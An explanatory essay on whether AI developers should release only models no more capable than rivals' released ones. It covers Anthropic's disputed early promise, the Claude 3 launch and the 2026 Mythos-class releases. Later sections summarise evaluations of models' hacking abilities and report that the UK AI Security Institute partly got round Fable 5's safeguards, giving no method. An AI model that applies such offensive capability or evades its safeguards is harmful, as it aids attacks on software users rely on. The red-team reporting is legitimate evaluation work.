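# Matching but not exceeding rivals' released AI models as a rule of restraint

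## The rule and the reasons given for it

An AI developer that adopts a match-not-exceed rule releases a model only if it is no more capable than the best one a rival has already released. The developer may still train stronger models, study them and use them in-house. The idea has circulated since about 2022, mostly among people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. They have usually had in mind Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which held its first model back for a time. The rule appeals to them because it seems to let a careful company work on a dangerous technology without bringing the danger closer.

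### Frontier models and how they reach the public

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, but official definitions differ on which models qualify. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the commitments AI companies made in May 2024, which cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *Our mission*, a statement by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund, uses a looser test. It defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A model can therefore qualify even if it is less capable than last month's best release. The Forum chose this broad definition to include more organisations.

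Other definitions make no comparison with rivals. SB 53, a 2025 California law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A June 2026 US executive order leaves the definition to a classified benchmarking process under the National Security Agency. Developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Neither approach helps much in applying a match-not-exceed rule, because models trained with the same amount of computation can differ considerably in capability, and developers cannot check their own models against a classified test.

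Developers can release a model in several ways. In a limited release, the developer gives access only to chosen partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page report on the model and gave a selected group of technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before similar tools spread. A developer can also sell access through an interface that customers connect to their own software, or put the model into a consumer product such as a chatbot. Or it can publish the model's trained parameters, called weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the resulting open-weight model, and nobody can reliably recall it.

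One model may take several of these routes, months apart. The June 2026 order could add an earlier stage. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes a planned framework under which developers would voluntarily give the federal government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment. People can therefore disagree about when a rival "released" a model even before they compare scores.

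### Why a worried developer would build one at all

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for doing safety research on frontier systems. Many of the most serious problems may appear only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. Researchers also need to watch how safety properties change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

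The same essay acknowledges that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the ones that matter.

These reasons support having a frontier model in the laboratory more strongly than they support selling one. The case for selling rests partly on money, since frontier training is expensive and a company with no product must find the funds elsewhere, and partly on influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "middle way" between two errors: not building, which forgoes the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers, and building too fast. A company on that middle way is supposed to change its rivals by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits join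 Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

Anthropic argues in its 2026 safety policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if responsible developers stood aside, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Readers may discount this argument because it justifies the company's own existence, but it explains why someone who thinks AI is dangerous might look for a rule about how to take part in developing it.

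### The rule in symbols

Write rᵢ for the capability of the model that developer i wants to release, and rⱼ for the capability of the best model that rival j has already released. Let Sᵢ be i's reference set, the list of developers whose releases count. Then i may release its model only if

rᵢ ≤ max rⱼ, taken over all j in Sᵢ.

Suppose the best released models of three developers, A, B and C, score 100, 95 and 80 on an invented scale, and each developer counts the other two as rivals. B and C may release models that score up to 100, but A may release nothing new that scores above 95.

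Oddly, A could not release a cheaper model scoring 98, although its customers already have one scoring 100. The simplest fix is to let a developer count its own past releases as well as its rivals', which raises A's limit to 100. A drafter who wants to hold the leader at its current level, rather than below it, needs to include this provision.

The public frontier, F, is the highest capability of any model that outsiders can use at a given date. Here it is 100. If outsiders can use every model that counts under the rule, a developer who obeys it cannot raise F, because outsiders can already use a model at least as capable as the new one. Formally, this is all the rule promises. It does not cover how many people use the new model, what it costs or how well its safeguards work.

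A developer's ceiling depends on which rivals are in its reference set. If C leaves out A, C's ceiling falls from 100 to 95. If B leaves out A, B's ceiling falls to 80, which is below what B already sells. Adding a rival can raise the ceiling but never lower it, so a developer that wants more room has a reason to count as many rivals as possible.

Two further quantities turn the inequality into something a company could apply. The margin, m, is the amount by which a new model may score above the best rival and still count as a match. Some margin is hard to avoid, since test scores are noisy. The lag window, L, is the time a developer must wait after a rival's release before releasing something as capable. With both in place, the rule for a release at date t becomes

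rᵢ(t) ≤ max rⱼ(t − L) + m,

where rⱼ(t − L) is the best that rival j had released by the earlier date.

Suppose A released its 100-point model two months ago, and its previous model scored 90. With a three-month lag window and no margin, C must still use the older scores, so its ceiling is B's 95. The ceiling rises to 100 a month later.

A margin has the opposite effect. With m = 2 and no lag, C may release a model at 102, B may then release one at 104, and C may follow at 106. The public frontier rises each time, though neither company breaks its rule. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that small increases in risk similarly go unnoticed and accumulate when companies judge their own risks against those of competitors.

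Models lead on some tasks and trail on others, so someone still has to judge whether one model exceeds another overall. The single capability score used above stands in for that judgement.

### Four versions that people confuse

People who discuss this kind of restraint often don't distinguish between four ideas, only two of which keep the public frontier where it is.

Staying behind means releasing only models that are weaker than the best rival's. According to a commenter in an online discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an Anthropic employee described a version of this rule: the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the front, so as not to speed up a race. Matching also permits models equal to the best rival's. Being "at the frontier" sets only a minimum, since under the Seoul wording a model that exceeds all others is as much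 a frontier model as one that equals them. A further rule is the promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier. The essay *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* traces that phrase to an impression that Amodei gave one listener, and notes that Anthropic had made no hard public commitment.

The table applies each version to the three developers. It assumes that "at the frontier" means within 5 points of F and that an advance is meaningful if it exceeds 2 points. Both numbers are invented because neither phrase specifies one.

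| Version | A (now at 100) | B (now at 95) | C (now at 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the best rival | below 95 | below 100 | below 100 |
| Match the best rival | up to 95 | up to 100 | up to 100 |
| Be "at the frontier" | 95 or more, no upper limit | 95 or more, no upper limit | 95 or more, no upper limit |
| Do not "meaningfully" advance the frontier | up to 102 | up to 102 | up to 102 |

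Suppose C has a new model ready. If it scores exactly 100, C may release it under every version of the rule except staying behind. If it scores 101, matching also forbids the release, but the "meaningfully" version allows it. If it scores 110, only the aim of being at the frontier allows the release, unless C can persuade people that ten points is not a meaningful advance, which it is free to try because the threshold is unstated.

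The last row also changes the point of comparison. An "advance" of the frontier starts from F, which includes A's own product, so A's ceiling is 102. Under the matching rule, with the same 2-point margin, it would be 97. The wording with "meaningfully" is therefore considerably looser for the developer in the lead, although it sounds like the matching rule plus a small allowance for error.

None of these versions limits what a developer trains, so they differ from pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains across developers so that safety work can keep up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a set capability level are created within a jurisdiction. C could follow a match-not-exceed rule perfectly while keeping a model that scores 150 on its own servers.

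### The case for following, and three doubts

The argument for the rule is that a company can follow its rivals and still keep most of what it wanted from leading, without raising the highest level of capability available to the public. It still has strong models to study, products to sell, and a voice with recruits, customers and governments. Amodei says that influence by example still works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully.

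The rule also avoids a common objection to unilateral restraint. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the company's 2026 retreat from an earlier promise by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A matching rule lets a developer advance when its competitors do, so it falls behind only as far as the lag window and the limits of its own abilities make it.

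Following rivals has a commercial downside. Amodei has said that holding Claude back lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That downside may be useful, though. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down, and argues that they help others judge intentions. A promise only to match rivals could work this way, provided outsiders can tell when the developer has broken it.

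The first doubt concerns that proviso. Its current wordings are vague enough that C could defend a release at 80, 100 or 110 by choosing the version that suits it after the fact. More precise drafting might solve this, but it would mean setting numbers that no developer will be comfortable with.

The second doubt is that a close follower may push the leader to go faster even if it never takes the lead, and rewording the rule would not remove this doubt. A company with a rival one step behind has less time for testing. *Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative*, an essay of March 2024, found it unlikely that Claude 3 would bring forward the next model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but possible that OpenAI would invest less in safety than it would with a larger lead. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, written the next month, suggests that a follower could instead slow the race, because comparable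 products split investment among several companies and weaken the leader's power over prices, which could leave less money for the race. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that it could exert its good influence from second or joint-first place. If he is right, this supports the rule, since his complaint counts more against leading than against following. These arguments do not settle how much pressure a follower one step behind exerts, which is an empirical question.

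The third doubt is that somebody has to go first. If A, B and C all adopt the rule and count only one another, no release can pass 100, so the rule halts public progress. If only B and C adopt it, A decides how fast the ceiling rises, and the restraint of B and C does nothing to make A careful.

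## Finding out what was promised: Anthropic since 2022

To judge whether a developer kept a match-not-exceed rule, one must first establish that it made one. This is hard to do for Anthropic, the best-known case. Some investors believed the company had promised not to push the public frontier, while people who knew it well had never heard of such a promise. The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models and advertised the largest as better than its rivals' models.

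The strongest evidence of a promise is text the company published under its own name, because the company chose the words and anyone can check them. A chief executive can also speak for the company, but the only record of a private conversation is the listener's memory. Most employees cannot commit the company to anything, so their recollections mainly show what people inside understood. Outsiders' beliefs are the weakest evidence, since many outsiders may be repeating one source.

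### What Anthropic published

The main text is the March 2023 essay in which Anthropic set out its reasons for building frontier models. Anthropic explains there that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks of any sort, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Those words sound like a promise to hold back when read alone, but a company can keep its methods secret and still sell the strongest model on the market.

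The next lines come closer to a rule about releases. Anthropic wrote that it aims to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it publishes nothing. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It had since begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

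That sentence explains one past decision and doesn't cover the next model. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back suggests that it thought it was ahead of the public frontier in 2022. The sentence uses the word "smaller", which is weaker than "closed", so Claude may still have been somewhat ahead when deployment began. If it was, the passage that most resembles a match-not-exceed rule describes a release that a strict version of the rule would have forbidden.

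The essay's strongest wording is that Anthropic "must make every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up dangerous deployments, but this was part of a trade-off that Anthropic called a balancing act. The essay discussed commitments in the future tense. Anthropic planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. Both plans concern Anthropic's own models and safeguards and don't depend on what a rival has released.

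In his public remarks from this period, Amodei seemed to favour following rivals, but he again set no limit. On a podcast run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, he said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations', but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter. He added that the company did a lot "to stay on the frontier" once the acceleration had happened.

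Anthropic published no commitment to let others go first, though a listener could reasonably conclude from all this that it preferred to do so.

### What Amodei told people in private

The evidence for an actual promise comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". He or someone else later took the remark down, but other people had already copied it.

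Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, then described a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gwern understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scale and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would give outsiders access only to "second-best models" and catch up only after someone else released a stronger one, so that it could stay relevant without feeding a race. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, although it could take in longer documents.

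One critic of the company has since reported that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, got the same impression as Moskovitz. This account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the other two.

Moskovitz and Gwern are credible witnesses, partly because they had little in common and talked to Amodei separately. But their accounts are not fully independent. Gwern wrote his well over a year after talking to Amodei, and only after seeing that Moskovitz had spoken. He said he had formed "the same impression everyone else seems to have". Neither man produced notes or a message from Amodei.

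Moskovitz's and Gwern's accounts also describe different rules. Moskovitz's version permits a launch that equals the best rival model, or beats it slightly, as long as the advance is not "meaningful". Gwern's keeps Anthropic's public models in second place until a rival moves. Both were attentive listeners, so they may have heard someone describe an attitude and each added the details themselves.

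### What employees remembered

Employees' recollections mostly suggest that Anthropic made no formal commitment. One who joined in 2023 wrote that even before joining, he had understood Anthropic's strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work, not as refusing to advance the state of the art. He had known many senior staff but could recall hearing of the supposed promise only once before Claude 3, from someone outside the company who had heard it from another outsider.

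This shows that the promise was not common knowledge, but it cannot establish what Amodei told an investor privately in 2022, before this employee joined. Another participant in the discussion said a different employee had confidently called the idea widespread inside the company that year. The first employee had seen the remark and thought it described general thinking about strategy.

At a social gathering, other staff were asked about Moskovitz's belief and said that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to holding back, though doing so might have been its working priority a couple of years earlier. Their answer fits most of the evidence. If they were right, Moskovitz and Gwern described the company's intentions correctly and were wrong only in thinking those intentions would last.

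Outsiders had begun to treat the restraint as a fact about Anthropic. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that contrasted the two companies on this point in passing. Gwern recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the paper as grounds for trying to remove her. The episode shows how widely people believed in the restraint, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic had promised anything.

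### Whether Claude 3 broke the supposed promise

When Anthropic launched Claude 3, it said that Opus, the largest of the three models, beat its peers on most of the common tests, including tests of undergraduate knowledge, basic mathematics and graduate-level reasoning. It described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also said that it expected to release frequent updates over the following months, which suggests that it was not waiting for rivals to move first.

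In Anthropic's published comparison, however, the GPT-4 scores came from the version OpenAI had first released a year earlier, in March 2023, except on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions. OpenAI had since released two previews of an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023 and January 2024. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that Turbo scored somewhat higher than the GPT-4 figures listed. People who compared Opus with the November preview found that Opus did worse on most of the tests, with GPQA the main exception.

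A match-not-exceed rule should compare a new model with the best model a rival has released by the launch date. That favours Anthropic, because Turbo was available when Opus launched. If the rule counts only rival models released some minimum time before the launch, the result depends on how long that is. With a three-month minimum, the November preview still counts and Opus stays within the limit on most tests. A six-month minimum excludes both previews, so the limit becomes the older GPT-4, which Anthropic said Opus had beaten.

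Some defenders made the weaker argument that Anthropic was still behind because OpenAI was bound to release something better soon. A matching rule cannot count unreleased models, because they do not raise the public frontier, and counting them would let any developer excuse any release by pointing to what its rivals probably have in the laboratory.

Opus's clear lead on GPQA, a difficult test, remained a problem for the defence. The lead might be a meaningful advance or a quirk of a model otherwise level with its rivals, and Moskovitz's wording gives no way to decide which. At least one critic, unsure at the launch, came to think over the following weeks that Opus had advanced the frontier, so experience with the model weakened the defence more than the early scores did.

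People also disagreed about how much weight to give Anthropic's advertising. Some argued that outsiders can hold a company to such a promise only by taking its public claims at face value, so Anthropic should be held responsible for leading the frontier if it announced that it did. Others replied that marketing departments always exaggerate, and that leaders and technical staff often disagree with their company's advertisements. Anthropic may therefore have kept within the supposed limit while telling customers that it had gone past it, though it would then have little ground to complain if people believed its advertising.

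In an informal poll, most respondents did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. One participant accepted that result but still thought the release was unreasonable, because the broken assurance mattered more to him than the release's immediate effects.

### Misleading assurance or loose talk

Critics who think Anthropic misled people stress that the company benefited, because investors and safety-minded recruits could support it more easily if they believed it would not race. Some critics think Amodei may have chosen words that reassured important supporters without binding him, and a few have raised the possibility that he lied. Others make a milder charge that they still consider serious. They argue that a company raising large sums to build a dangerous technology should notice when its backers misunderstand a central part of its plan, and correct them.

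The critics also cite a leaked pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That seems hard to reconcile with a plan to sell second-best products. Gwern saw no contradiction, since a company can build a long lead internally and release only enough to keep up. Another reader suggested that Anthropic might have meant to pull far ahead of new entrants while staying level with OpenAI. A third found it hard to believe that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised to sell nothing better than its main competitor did. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised more while telling investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

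The more charitable explanation is that Amodei described how the company was thinking, his listeners took this as a promise, and it came to sound firmer with each retelling. The published texts and the testimony of the employee who joined in 2023 both fit this account. One sceptic added that hardly any company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in investment could have kept such a promise, and that people who believed in it had let their hopes mislead them.

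A third possibility is that Amodei meant what he said in October 2022 and changed his mind after ChatGPT set off a commercial race. Several observers date the change to late 2022 or early 2023. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 then set a different kind of limit, which ties Anthropic's safeguards to what its own models can do, and did not mention rivals' releases. Some readers thought this policy replaced the earlier intention, while others thought it added to it and still expected Anthropic to stay at or behind the frontier.

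The surviving evidence does not establish what Amodei intended, but it supports a narrower criticism fairly well. By March 2024 Anthropic had strong reason to know that some of its supporters believed it had made a promise, and people asked it directly whether it meant to push the frontier. It let the confusion continue. A short public statement would have answered them, though the company might have lost some goodwill whatever it said.

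### Where Anthropic stood in 2026

In October 2026 Amodei explained the strategy more clearly in a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine complaints about Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, dates Calvin's criticism to 19 October and Amodei's reply on X to 21 October.

Several of Calvin's complaints concerned capacity: a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. A match-not-exceed rule would permit all of these, because it limits only releases. Calvin also complained about Anthropic's comment, after the White House concluded an accord with AI companies that autumn, that "you can't do safety from second place". This complaint was closer to the old dispute, because Gwern had understood that Anthropic meant to keep its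 public models in second place.

In his reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the second-place comment better, but he defended the idea behind it. He wrote that the company's strategy had "always" been a "race to the top", his name for changing rivals by example. He said he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

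Constantin's news report turned this into a claim that the strategy works only at the frontier. Amodei's claim was weaker, since a strategy can be much more effective at the frontier and still work elsewhere. The error is instructive because it happened within hours, when the original text was easy to check, whereas Moskovitz and Gwern had no text to check.

Even Amodei's exact words do not quite rule out matching, since a company that only equals the best rival model is also "at the frontier". But elsewhere in the reply he counted the delay of the Mythos-class models as a commercial sacrifice, because it had probably used up much of "a several-month model lead". A developer that had promised only to match its rivals could not have exploited that lead commercially, so Amodei evidently thought that Anthropic was free to do so.

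His use of "always" does less to settle the older question. A company could have pursued a race to the top in 2022 by following closely behind OpenAI, and if he learned the lesson through repeated experience, he may not yet have learned it when he spoke to Gwern. In his November essay, Amodei argued that where many actors can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends on how they build it. That gives a careful company a reason to take part, but it doesn't settle whether the company should also be ahead of everyone else. On that question, he relies mainly on his experience of what influences other companies.

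A large group of critics attacked the strategy the same month in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026), in the centre's own newsletter, the centre led the effort and the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

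The signatories complain of weakened safety pledges, but the statement does not mention the supposed promise about the frontier. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the centre's more detailed charges, which do not mention it either: that Anthropic promotes self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The main accusation is about what Anthropic builds, so the company could have followed a match-not-exceed rule on every launch since 2022 and still faced it. The signatories would probably not agree on a remedy, since they include campaigners for a pause in AI development as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible.

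Some individual critics have addressed the underlying reasoning. Fortune (2026) quoted a departing researcher who wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that this belief is enough in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is not confident about whether a company may build a technology that threatens everyone because it expects to do so more safely. But he argues that a company that takes on that task also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, matching rivals' releases would be far too little.

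### What a written rule would have had to specify

A one-page written statement in 2022 could have prevented most of this dispute. The table lists what the statement would have needed to contain and what people argued about because it didn't exist.

| What the rule should state | What people disputed without it |
|---|---|
| Whether it is a commitment or a current strategy, and who adopted it | Moskovitz understood a commitment; employees remembered a priority |
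| Whether it limits training, publishing research or releasing models | Readers applied a sentence about publishing research to the release of models |
| Whether the company may equal the best rival or must stay behind it | Gwern heard "second-best"; Moskovitz heard no "meaningful" advance |
| Which rival model counts, by version and date | Anthropic compared Opus with the first GPT-4; its defenders used GPT-4 Turbo |
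| Which tests count, and how large a lead on them is too large | Opus led on GPQA and trailed Turbo on most other tests |
| Who decides, and whether the company's own advertising is evidence | Anthropic claimed to lead the frontier; its defenders said it did not |
| How the company can change or end the rule | Readers disagreed about whether the 2023 policy had replaced it |

A minimal version might read: "We will not release a model that scores more than two points above the best rival model available to the public on the day of release. Scores are the average of the tests listed below, as measured by the evaluator named below. This rule applies until 90 days after we publish notice of a change." The numbers are invented, and the words "release", "rival" and "available" need definitions. Even so, an outsider with the scores could have applied it to Claude 3 in an afternoon.

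The notice period is the easiest part to write and would have done the most good. Anthropic may have had sound reasons to change course once ChatGPT had started a race. A rule with a notice period would have let it do so, and Moskovitz and anyone deciding whether to work there would have learned of the change from the company before the launch.

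## Deciding what counts as a release

Under a match-not-exceed rule, a rival's release raises the ceiling, so the rule's drafter must define "release". It could mean announcing a model and publishing its scores, giving it to chosen partners, selling access through an interface, opening it to anyone who signs up, or posting its weights for download.

Anthropic's Mythos-class models, whose delay Amodei counted as a commercial sacrifice, show how much depends on the choice.

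### The Mythos-class models, February to July 2026

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model, published its scores and said it would not make it generally available. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, according to a footnote in the card.

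Anthropic gave the model to partners instead. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven of them and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build AI models, were among the partners, though Anthropic's terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had better safeguards.

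*Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) records that OpenAI made the model available to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 23 April, and to developers through its API a day later. In OpenAI's launch comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on a web-research test but trailed it on the others, so at that date GPT-5.5 was the model Anthropic could match but not exceed under the rule. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published by OpenAI on 7 May, announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer guardrails for vetted defenders.

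On 28 May Anthropic released another model, Opus 4.8, and said that all customers would get Mythos-level models within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 9 June it released one in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

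The general release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, it said, it could not check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, as Bove also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

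### What each event gives away

An announcement with scores warns the public about a model without giving them anything to use. Rivals learn that a capability is within reach and roughly how far behind they are, and the developer cannot take that knowledge back. Announcements are also the easiest trigger to game. A developer could announce a model it never means to sell, or publish scores from an expensive configuration that no customer will get, and a rival could treat either as permission to release a matching model. Even honest announcements can confuse people. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the public argument about Mythos Preview to two versions with the same name, an early internal checkpoint with hacking skills close to GPT-5.5's and the much stronger version that partners received in April.

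A limited release gives partners real use of the model, and the public benefits indirectly when those partners fix software. The developer can later close partners' accounts, but they will still know about the vulnerabilities they found. A developer could game this trigger by continually adding partners. Anthropic's group had grown to about 200 organisations by June, according to Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). OpenAI had let nearly 200 partners try GPT-5.5 before its launch as ordinary early testing, so the number of partners alone does not distinguish a limited release from a test. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Qualifying security teams can apply to join, which makes the programme more like a product with an entry requirement than a hand-picked list.

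A paid interface is a less clear trigger than it looks, because access to it can be restricted. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes one such case. Amazon's cloud service offered the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic declined to release it generally. Anthropic had set a price of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $125 per million written for partners who used up their free credits, but nearly everyone was shut out. If gated access counts, this trigger is the same as limited release, and if it doesn't, the trigger is almost the same as general availability.

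Once any customer can pay to use a model, rivals gain a good deal, because they can probe it and try to train their own models on its answers. Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards against this copying and against use of the model to build frontier systems. Its *System Card* (2026) for the June models explains that the company was worried about speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. A developer can cut off paid access at any time. It can also exploit a rule that counts paid access as a release by setting a very high price or a tiny quota, so that the model is on sale but hardly anyone uses it.

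General availability is the widest public access that a developer can still withdraw, as Anthropic did on 12 June, although rivals keep whatever they have learned. A developer could game this definition mainly through its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 routes suspicious cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic could therefore truthfully describe its 9 June release as the general release of its strongest model or, as far as hacking was concerned, as the release of nothing new.

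A rule should count what users can get from a model, including what they can get by evading its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliable help with a complete long one.

Downloadable weights give rivals and the public full access to a model, including the ability to remove its safeguards, and nobody can reverse the release. If the rule treats downloadable weights as a release, a developer could still exploit it by attaching a restrictive licence or by posting a much smaller model under the same name. The rule should also specify whether stolen weights count, because theft raises the public frontier even though no developer has released anything.

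### Where Anthropic stood under each trigger

Outside testers mostly compared the models on hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A few weeks later GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

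On those figures, the two models were nearly level. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. AISI warned that a later iteration of the same model can change its estimates, so a rule should identify the model's version as well as its name.

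Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The central estimates imply a gap of roughly four months of normal progress, although the intervals overlap. Some of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. On the harder ExploitBench, Anthropic measured 69% for Mythos Preview and 34% for GPT-5.5.

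The products on general sale ranked differently. Before GPT-5.5, they were close. Opus 4.6 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on AISI's network attack, but in OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.4 beat the newer Opus 4.7 on most tests. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7, but left out Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored higher on most tests but lower on SWE-Bench Pro, which involves fixing real software problems (58.6% against 64.3%). *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic regained the overall lead in June, when its new model topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent combined score.

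The table compares Anthropic with its rivals on four dates. For announcements, limited releases and gated interfaces, the comparison covers hacking, where the evidence is best.

| Trigger | 7 April | 24 April | 7 May | 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement with scores | Ahead | Ahead, by a disputed amount | Level or ahead | Level or ahead |
| Limited release | Ahead | Ahead, by a disputed amount | Level or ahead | Level or ahead |
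| Paid interface, counting gated accounts | Ahead | Ahead, by a disputed amount | Level or ahead | Level or ahead |
| General availability | Close | Behind on most tests | Behind on most tests | Ahead overall, close on hacking |
| Downloadable weights | Behind, with none offered | Behind | Behind | Behind |

The entries for 7 May are uncertain because the best evidence on GPT-5.5-Cyber comes from one unnamed source. That source said the model was roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), but Epoch AI's estimates for the underlying GPT-5.5 suggest that Anthropic was still ahead.

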